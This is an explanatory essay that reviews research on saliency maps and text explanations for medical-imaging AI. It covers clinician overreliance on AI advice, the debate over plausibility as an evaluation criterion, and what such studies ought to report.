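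Participants liked text explanations best, even though these led to the most overreliance. Text's average rank among the four conditions was 1.85, ahead of text with maps (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and maps alone (3.11). The same network made all the suggestions, but the team told participants that each condition used a different AI. Participants guessed that the one with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

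Clinicians also found an explanation more useful when they agreed with the AI's suggestion, though this difference was smaller for saliency maps than for text. Asking about usefulness instead of plausibility therefore doesn't prevent agreement from affecting the rating.

Maps increased the time participants spent on an X-ray only slightly, from 36.0 to 39.6 seconds. Participants spent no longer on X-rays with incorrect explanations than on those with correct ones. Incorrect explanations might have slowed them down if they had been checking carefully. But the researchers timed each case as a whole, so they could easily have missed a brief second look at a map.

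### When all the advice is right

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested arrows drawn on chest X-rays. A senior radiologist selected eight X-rays, wrote the findings and diagnosis for each, and added arrows pointing to the abnormality. Each of the 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians saw four cases with arrows and four without. Half believed the advice came from an AI, and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

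The team analysed only six of the cases, because one X-ray was normal and another was missing its arrows due to a technical fault. Arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042). The radiologists' gain of 3.41 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.120).

These results don't establish that arrows help non-radiologists more. The two gains differ by only about two points, and the radiologists had less room to improve. Radiologists were right 94.6% of the time when they saw arrows and advice labelled as coming from the AI, compared with 86.8% for non-radiologists. Arrows also seemed to help radiologists considerably on the hardest case.

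A bigger limitation is that all the advice was correct. The team measured accuracy as the physician's final agreement with that advice, so arrows that made physicians accept any advice, right or wrong, would have produced the same gain. Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice to test an ideal case, and they don't claim that arrows protect against errors. In their earlier study with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and the team expects that these participants would have failed too.

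The non-radiologists also rated the quality of the advice 0.24 points higher (out of 7) when it came with arrows. This rating was the average of four answers, one of which was how much the physician agreed with the findings. Anything that increases agreement will therefore raise the rating, whatever physicians think of the arrows.

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, compared local explanations, which concern the image being read, with global ones, which concern how the model works more generally. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI assistant. The type of explanation affected their diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of it. Researchers who only ask doctors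 whether an explanation influenced them could therefore miss a real effect. Because the assistant was simulated, the experiment tests how physicians respond to a type of explanation, not how good a working model's explanations would be.

### Tumour outlines on breast images

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images without help, then ten in each of four conditions with AI advice, which added detail step by step. One network classified the image, and another estimated where the tumour was. The AI had been right on 81% of images in testing.

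With the AI's label alone, clinicians were right 73.6% of the time. The other conditions compare with it as follows, with an asterisk for statistically significant differences:

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI (5-point scale) | Trust (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and probabilities | +0.5 points | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Label, probabilities and tumour location | −7.3 points* | +0.04 | +0.06 |
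| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | −6.8 points* | −0.15* | −0.15 |

Clinicians did better with any of the four kinds of AI advice than without help, but showing the tumour's location reduced the benefit.

The study doesn't show why accuracy fell. When the location first appeared, average agreement with the AI stayed about the same, so clinicians can't simply have become more sceptical of all the AI's advice. The outlines may have misled them into following more wrong labels and fewer right ones, or the AI may have been wrong more often on those ten images. Separate accuracy figures for right and wrong advice would have helped to settle the question, but Rezaeian and colleagues didn't report them. Everyone also went through the conditions in the same order, so tiredness could have lowered accuracy towards the end.

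None of the added detail changed trust significantly, but clinicians reported 0.75 to 0.94 points more trust in all four AI conditions than before the experiment. Trust rose even when the AI gave only a label. If the team had tested only the version with tumour locations, it could have mistaken this rise for an effect of the explanation.

Agreement and trust were very strongly correlated (0.85). Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that trust depends heavily on whether the AI's advice matches the clinician's own decision. The survey's layout may also have contributed to the correlation, because clinicians answered the two questions together for every image, as the reporting radiographers did.

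### A review of 51 studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical-imaging AI. They found 51, with a median of 10 clinicians each. Heatmaps and other methods that score the importance of parts of the input appeared in 37. The reviewers considered only eight studies to be at low risk of bias. (They put 13 at moderate risk and 31 at high risk, which adds up to 52, so they have apparently counted one study twice.)

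They then recorded the direction of the effect in studies that had measured an outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Safety" here means whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions uncritically. Only six studies tested this explicitly, and two found a benefit.

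The row for diagnostic decisions looks more encouraging than it should. Ud Din and colleagues list the neurosurgeon study among the positive results, but they note elsewhere that its maps added nothing significant to the AI's prediction. Other positive results may also reflect the benefit of having AI at all. Twenty of the studies were descriptive, with no comparison condition, so they can't separate clinicians' opinion of an explanation from their opinion of the AI.

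A count of positive results also doesn't measure the size of each effect, and not all the participants were clinicians. One of the eight low-risk studies tested 118 people without medical expertise, who make up about a seventh of the 861 participants described as clinicians in the review.

### The emergency departments

Ud Din and colleagues give special weight to a study from real emergency departments, but the study doesn't support their description of it. They write that 45 physicians saw Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients and did not change their diagnoses.

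In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) surveyed 45 emergency physicians in California during the first wave of the pandemic. The AI coloured each chest X-ray by the probability of pneumonia at every pixel. The colours showed the AI's prediction itself, not a Grad-CAM explanation of a separate diagnosis.

The physicians answered three short questions about 202 X-rays. In 41 responses (20%), they reported that the coloured overlay had contributed to their decisions. They could name more than one kind of decision:

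| What the overlay contributed to | Responses out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Diagnostic tests | 11 |
| Length of stay in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Admission or discharge | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the AI, and some of those tests were positive. By their own account, then, the overlay affected care. But Carlile and colleagues didn't record diagnoses before and after the physicians saw the overlay, and had no comparison group. "Contributed to the final diagnosis" could mean that the overlay changed a physician's mind or that it confirmed what she already thought.

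Ud Din and colleagues rate this study at low risk of bias. Carlile and colleagues are more cautious, describing their survey as a source of hypotheses and warning that the physicians who chose to answer may have been unusually enthusiastic or critical. The survey can't show how often physicians followed wrong predictions, because it didn't break down their responses by whether the AI had been right.

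### Agreement with deliberately wrong predictions

One of the two negative safety results comes from *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians in this study complied with the AI in 86% of all cases, half of which were deliberately misclassified. Ud Din and colleagues mistakenly report 86% as the rate for the misclassified cases alone.

Ten clinicians each judged 10 patients with COVID-19, for whom the AI had predicted either hospital admission or care at home. Clinicians agreed with the AI in 86 of the 100 judgments, and the AI was wrong in 50 of the 100. Even if all 14 disagreements concerned wrong predictions, clinicians still agreed with 36 of those 50, so they accepted between 72% and 100% of the wrong predictions.

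That is high, but not all of it is overreliance. The team counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what had happened to the patient during the pandemic, but the two clinicians who thought aloud while answering found many of these cases borderline. Clinicians also didn't give their own decision first, so nobody knows how many would have disagreed with the AI without seeing its prediction. The five correct predictions always came before the five wrong ones, which gave clinicians time to learn that the AI was reliable. The team chose this order so that early mistakes wouldn't prejudice clinicians against the explanations.

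Every clinician in the study saw three explanations for every patient, so without a comparison group or condition that lacked them, the study cannot show what the explanations contributed. The explanations described a table of patient data, such as age, blood tests and numbers extracted from a chest X-ray, and none highlighted part of an image. The 86% figure is therefore not evidence that saliency maps cause overreliance.

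Clinicians' attitudes to AI poorly predicted how often they agreed with it. The two who were sceptical of AI agreed with it 90% of the time, slightly more than the average. Three who described themselves as familiar with AI agreed between 70% and 80% of the time. With only ten participants, these differences may be due to chance.

### What the safety tests found

The other negative safety result comes from the breast-imaging study, which did not separate right advice from wrong. Neither negative result therefore shows that highlights increase overreliance.

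The two positive results come from methods other than ordinary heatmaps, so they don't show that highlights reduce acceptance of wrong advice. In one study, 10 clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such methods work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of looking passively at a coloured region. This is plausible, but the studies were small, and too few studies have compared these methods with saliency maps under the same conditions to be sure.

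A 2026 study from after the review's search complicates the explanation. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises the study, in which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested how radiologists use text explanations from large language models. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnostic performance. A differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the findings, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Radiologists routinely use such lists, which also present alternatives, so offering alternatives may not be enough unless doctors also have a reason to weigh them against each other.

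Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) provide the best direct evidence on heatmaps and wrong advice in the review by Ud Din and colleagues. They collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. According to the review, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. The reviewers left the study out of their main counts because its researchers had designed the explanations by hand. This limits how far the result applies to computed maps, but the highlights didn't help even though hand-made ones can avoid the random errors of a saliency method.

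### How ratings can improve when decisions don't

Suppose a doctor reads 100 X-rays with an AI that is right on 80 of them. These invented numbers show what could happen when the software adds a map:

| Invented data | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed | 70 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong suggestions followed | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All suggestions followed | 80 | 88 |
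| Correct answers | 80 | 80 |

With maps, the clinician agrees with the AI on 88 X-rays instead of 80. She follows four more right suggestions and four more wrong ones, so her accuracy stays at 80%. If she trusts the AI more and rates its maps higher whenever she agrees with it, her average trust and average map rating will both rise. A researcher who measured only trust, ratings and overall accuracy would conclude that she liked the maps and that they did no harm.

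With the maps, she is worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Without them, she followed 87.5% of the right suggestions and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. With them, she followed 92.5% and 70%, a gap of 22.5 points. At a hospital where the AI was right less often, the same change in behavior would lower her accuracy.

Doctors can also rate explanations more highly without changing their decisions. The interviews with neurosurgeons suggested that a doctor can approve of the region a map highlights and still keep her diagnosis. The map may also add little to the AI's label, since a radiologist who reads "pneumonia" already knows where to look.

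Doctors may also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of explanation and often overestimated their own understanding. The physicians in Prinster and colleagues' experiment were similarly unaware of how explanations had affected them. A doctor who believes she has checked the AI's reasoning will probably give the explanation a good rating, even if she would have missed an error.

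Nagendran and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking to study how physicians examined explanations of safe and unsafe AI advice. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

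## What plausibility ratings can be used for

Doctors can approve of a saliency map and still miss the error it might have revealed, so researchers disagree about whether plausibility should count in a map's favour. Many already use it, and Jin and colleagues note that it was the most popular of twelve criteria in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review in which 62 of the 181 papers used it. Developers usually compute a plausibility score from existing annotations instead of asking people for ratings. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) calls for more tests on people.

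### The argument against plausibility

In *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (2023), Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that developers should not choose or train explanation methods for plausibility. They later expanded the article into *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, last revised in May 2025.

They start from the purpose of a saliency map, which is to show how the model reached its prediction. A doctor's outline of a tumour shows what she would rely on, but the model may rely on something else, so her outline is the wrong answer key for the map. Let $E$ be the map, $R$ the parts of the image the model relied on, $H$ the parts the doctor marks and $s$ a measure of similarity. Then

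$$\text{faithfulness} = s(E, R), \qquad \text{plausibility} = s(E, H)$$

Plausibility could substitute for faithfulness only if $R$ and $H$ were always close. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection, arguing that human knowledge of a task is independent of the model, so comparing a map with that knowledge reveals nothing useful about the model's inner workings.

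A plausibility score also does not separate the quality of the model from the quality of the mapping method. If a developer retrains a network and its maps move onto the tumour, the network may have learned to rely on the tumour, which is a real improvement. If she keeps the network and switches to a method that produces more plausible maps, the network still relies on the same features as before. Jin and colleagues compare the mapping method to a telescope, which does not affect the objects it shows. They also found that, across twelve methods, average plausibility on brain scans correlated only moderately with plausibility on knee scans. A method that scores well on one task may therefore not score well on another.

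People generally take a plausible explanation as a sign that the conclusion is right, but nothing in the design of saliency methods ensures this. One neurosurgeon told the researchers that he was satisfied with a map and could trust the prediction, but the prediction was wrong.

To test whether plausible maps increase trust, the team went back to the neurosurgeons' ratings and divided them by whether the surgeon's final grade matched the AI's:

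| Surgeon's final grade | Readings | Average map rating | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 649 | 6.45 | 7 |
| Different from the AI's | 95 | 3.82 | 4 |

The original study did not report this comparison of individual readings, and the gap of 2.6 points is large. However, surgeons changed only 13 grades after seeing a map, so in at least 731 of these 744 readings they had already agreed or disagreed with the AI before the map appeared. The map can't have caused their position in those readings, so the result doesn't support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that plausible maps made surgeons more likely to agree with the AI.

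The team adjusted for how easy each scan was, using surgeons' average accuracy. But when the AI gets an easy scan wrong, most surgeons will disagree with it, so accuracy is a poor proxy for agreement with the AI. The statistical test also treats repeated ratings by the same surgeon as independent. The result is good evidence that ratings correlate with agreement, but only weak evidence that the maps persuade surgeons. The chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues gives better evidence of persuasion, though by text explanations rather than maps.

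If plausible explanations persuade people, a method that makes every map more plausible will also make wrong predictions more convincing. Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods on the same 370 glioma predictions and found that methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading maps (plausible maps of wrong predictions). This is close to true by definition, since every method explained the same wrong predictions.

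The number of misleading maps is also a poor guide on its own. Suppose a model is right on 880 of 1,000 predictions and a developer has two methods to choose from:

| Invented data | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible maps among right predictions | 40% | 90% |
| Plausible maps among wrong predictions | 30% | 40% |
| Misleading maps | 36 | 48 |
| Chance that the prediction is right if the map is plausible | 91% | 94% |
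| Chance that the prediction is right if the map is implausible | 86% | 55% |

Method B produces more misleading maps, but it gives a doctor far more information about which predictions to doubt. Average plausibility is a bad basis for choosing a method, because it can rise while the difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions stays the same.

### Whether plausible maps are easier to understand

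Supporters of plausibility can reply that doctors have to understand a map before they can use it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), which is about AI in education, treats plausibility as necessary for understanding and understanding as necessary for usefulness.

Jin and colleagues accept that plausible maps are easier to follow, but they attribute this to the doctor's own reasoning. A map links a highlighted region to a tumour grade without explaining the link. The surgeon has to infer that the region is bright because the tumour has taken up contrast dye, and that such brightness suggests a high grade. She can do this only when the map highlights something she recognises. The neurosurgeons accordingly preferred maps that missed part of a tumour to maps that coloured areas outside it.

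The team proposes having the software supply the missing steps. In their example, a network relied on both the bee's legs and the flower in a picture of a bee on a flower. An unlabelled saliency map with a plausibility score of 0.4 leaves the viewer unsure what the network used. Adding the words "legs, flower" makes this clear and shows that the network relied on a false clue, the flower, but the score stays at 0.4. Plausibility is therefore not strictly necessary for understanding, though viewers may need it to understand an unlabelled saliency map.

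### Whether plausible maps improve decisions

Another defence of plausible maps is that they encourage doctors to use an accurate AI, which should improve average performance. Jin and colleagues object that this manipulates doctors' trust. They compare it to rewarding auditors for favourable reports, when an auditor's job is to find problems. Developers can encourage use more honestly by showing doctors how accurate the AI is, which raised the neurosurgeons' trust before they had seen any maps.

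Persuasion alone also can't make a doctor and an AI better together than either is separately. Suppose the AI's accuracy is $c$, the doctor's is $h$, and she follows the AI in a share $p$ of cases whether it is right or wrong. If she otherwise relies on her own independent diagnosis, their joint accuracy is

$$p\,c + (1-p)\,h$$

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one. To do better, she has to accept right predictions more often than wrong ones. A map can help her do that only if maps for right predictions look different from maps for wrong ones. But she may not need a map, since the clinicians in the ear study saw only the predicted categories and still accepted right predictions much more often than wrong ones.

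The 2023 version of the argument left one use for plausibility, and a 2024 revision kept it. Because studies with people are slow and expensive, developers can compute a plausibility score $P$ as a rough substitute for a user's reaction. They then check how closely it follows something the user wants to detect, $G$:

$$\text{utility} = \text{corr}(P, G)$$

If $G$ is whether the prediction is right, the correlation between $P$ and $G$ measures informative plausibility. $G$ could also be a known fault in the model, such as reliance on a false clue. Jin and colleagues cite a study of enlarged hearts on chest X-rays in which only two of six methods scored well at marking a known false clue. In these tests, developers aim for a strong correlation, not a high average $P$.

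### A framework that keeps plausibility

Lago and colleagues work at the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, the part of the US Food and Drug Administration that deals with medical devices. They published their framework for assessing explanations as a preprint in June 2025 and in a journal in January 2026, with a disclaimer that it is not the agency's policy. It has four criteria, in this order:

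1. Consistency: the map stays much the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or a lower X-ray dose.
2. Plausibility: the map overlaps the region an expert would consider relevant.
3. Fidelity, their term for faithfulness.
4. Usefulness: clinicians work better or faster with the explanation than without it.

Developers can test the first three on existing images, so the order keeps poor methods from taking up clinicians' time.

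The framework's main measure of plausibility is intersection over union (IoU). If $M$ is the set of highlighted pixels and $L$ the set of pixels in the lesion,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both the lesion and the highlighted area, divided by the number in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If a lesion covers 100 pixels and the map highlights 100, 50 of which fall on the lesion, the two cover 150 pixels together and the IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33.

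A map has many shades, so someone has to choose a cut-off for what counts as highlighted. If a stricter cut-off leaves only the brightest 40 pixels in the example, and all of them lie inside the lesion, the IoU rises to 0.40 although the map is the same. The measure also favours filled shapes over outlines. On a square lesion 10 pixels wide, a map that marks only the one-pixel border covers 36 of the 100 pixels and scores 0.36. A solid square 12 pixels wide that covers the whole lesion scores 100/144, or 0.69. If the network had relied on the lesion's ragged edge to call it malignant, the border map would be the faithful one but would still score lower.

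Lago and colleagues tried their criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. They compared Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network in turn and measures how the prediction changes, with Eigen CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern in the feature maps. Ablation CAM scored higher on both plausibility and fidelity.

The software that made these images recorded where the lesions were, so no expert marked them. According to the website of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, on evaluating explanations, comparing a map with a known answer tests fidelity if the way the data were made fixes what the model has to rely on, and plausibility if people supplied the answer. Synthetic images can come in pairs that are identical except for the lesion, and a network that tells such pairs apart must be responding to it. High overlap between the map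 and the lesion on those images is some evidence of faithfulness. The same score on real mammograms would be much weaker evidence, since a network could pick up other differences between patients.

For real images, Lago and colleagues suggest using outlines drawn by expert radiologists and adding eye tracking to record the surrounding areas that readers also look at. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, recommends accepting several valid human explanations and considering the rater's expertise. In medical imaging, that could mean comparing each map with several specialists' outlines and reporting the range of scores.

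### Where the two sides conflict

Much of the dispute arises because the two groups are asking different questions. Jin and colleagues ask whether a plausible map shows that a method explains the model. Lago and colleagues agree that it doesn't, and warn that a plausible map can mislead if it misrepresents how the model reached its decision. But they are asking which methods are worth testing on clinicians. *Explanation Alignment* describes another use, in which researchers compute the overlap between maps and annotations across a dataset to study how a model behaves. If the maps are faithful, a low score may point to images where the model relies on the background.

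They do conflict over whether an implausible map should count against a method. Lago and colleagues test plausibility before fidelity because an implausible explanation "may lack meaningful insight", whatever its connection to the model. But they also describe a flawed classifier that separates sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the image background. A faithful map would highlight that information and get a low plausibility score. A developer who followed the order strictly could reject the map before testing its fidelity, and so miss the flaw. The framework sets no pass marks, so developers can avoid this by testing fidelity regardless of the plausibility score.

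*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, includes plausibility partly because it makes people more accepting of explanations. Jin and colleagues, however, regard this acceptance as a danger when the prediction is wrong.

Measuring plausibility is still useful in practice, despite these objections. Clinicians will judge maps by plausibility whether or not researchers approve, and a radiologist will notice colour outside the lungs. Jin and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that users verify an AI's decisions in this way. Developers therefore need to know how plausible the maps look, separately for right and wrong predictions, to anticipate when the maps will reassure doctors or put them off. This doesn't mean that a higher average plausibility rating is better.

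### What each claim needs

Companies and researchers may use the same ratings to support very different claims about a map:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does a plausibility rating supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors like the map | Ratings of different maps for the same prediction | Yes, with that comparison |
| It finds the lesion | Overlap with outlines by experts who have not seen the AI's output | Only roughly |
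| It reflects the model | Tests that alter the image or the network | No |
| It helps doctors catch errors | Responses to right and wrong advice, with and without the map | No |
| It makes care safer | Patients' outcomes, with and without the map | No |

A high average rating for a single kind of map is weak evidence even that doctors like the map, because they may have rated it highly because they liked the diagnosis. The pathologists gave better evidence, since they compared five maps of each prediction.

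When experts can outline a lesion, the overlap between their outline and the saliency map is usually a better measure of location than a rating, because the person drawing the outline doesn't need to know what the AI predicted. Ratings are more useful for diseases without clear borders, such as a faint haze across both lungs.

One way to test whether a saliency map reflects the model is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones and make the map again. If the new map looks the same, the original can't be showing what the network learned. Passing this test doesn't prove that a map is faithful, and Lago and colleagues caution that randomizing the weights also reduces the model's accuracy, which makes the result harder to interpret. Plausibility ratings can't replace the test, because raters see only the finished map.

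A doctor who uses maps to catch errors will also reject some right predictions, and this costs more as models outperform the people reading their output. Suppose she uses her own diagnosis whenever the map looks implausible. Let $q_r$ and $q_w$ be the shares of right and wrong predictions with implausible maps. If her errors are unrelated to the AI's and to how the map looks, she gains a correct diagnosis in a share $(1-c)\,q_w\,h$ of all cases and loses one in a share $c\,q_r\,(1-h)$. The habit improves on simply following the AI only if

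$$\frac{q_w}{q_r} > \frac{c\,(1-h)}{(1-c)\,h}$$

"Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These results show how far a model's diagnostic accuracy can exceed that of doctors, though they don't concern saliency maps.

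| Cases | AI accuracy | Doctors' accuracy | How many times as common implausible maps must be among wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon study | 88% | 82% | 1.6 |
| Microsoft, typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 4.5 |
| Microsoft, very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 8.7 |

If maps looked implausible for 30% of right predictions and 50% of wrong ones, the ratio would be about 1.7, barely enough for the neurosurgeons to benefit from overruling predictions with implausible maps. On Microsoft's very hard cases, doing so would lower accuracy from 83% to about 70%. The real loss could be larger, because the cases the AI gets wrong are probably difficult for doctors too. When the model is much more accurate than the doctor, an implausible map is rarely enough reason to overrule the prediction.

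The claim that saliency maps make care safer is the hardest to support. A reading study can show that doctors reject more wrong advice when they have the maps, but doctors in these studies work from archived images, often without the patient's history, and see an unusual share of AI errors. Evidence of safety would have to come from clinics, where researchers could compare missed diagnoses, delays and unnecessary treatment between doctors using the AI with maps and doctors using the same AI without them.

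### What a study should report

The most useful thing researchers can publish is a file with one row per reading. Each row needs anonymous codes for the doctor and image, the doctor's diagnosis at every stage, the AI's prediction, the reference diagnosis and the map rating. If privacy rules prevent this, the article should give:

- the average rating and number of readings for each combination of initial agreement and AI correctness, with the number of doctors and images behind each average
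- the difference in ratings of the same map between doctors who initially agreed and those who didn't, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated ratings by the same person
- the acceptance rate for right and wrong predictions, with its denominator, and how many changes followed the prediction and how many followed the map
- the exact wording of the rating question, and what doctors had already seen and answered when they reached it
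- the results of any blinded or swapped-map condition
- the mapping method, its smoothing and colour settings, and how it did on a test of faithfulness
- how the researchers chose the images and established the right diagnoses, including any doubtful labels
- the doctors' specialties and experience, and how many dropped out

The new analysis of the neurosurgeons' ratings shows why initial agreement needs its own row. Its group of 649 readings combines those in which the surgeon agreed with the AI from the start and 44 in which the surgeon switched to the AI's grade after seeing its prediction. Those 44 are especially informative because the surgeon first read the scan differently from the AI, then changed her mind before seeing the map. If maps were rated as highly in these readings as in those with initial agreement, that would suggest ratings depend more on the surgeon's current diagnosis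 than on her first impression of the scan. Jin and colleagues have published the code and data for their analysis, which may make it possible to check this.
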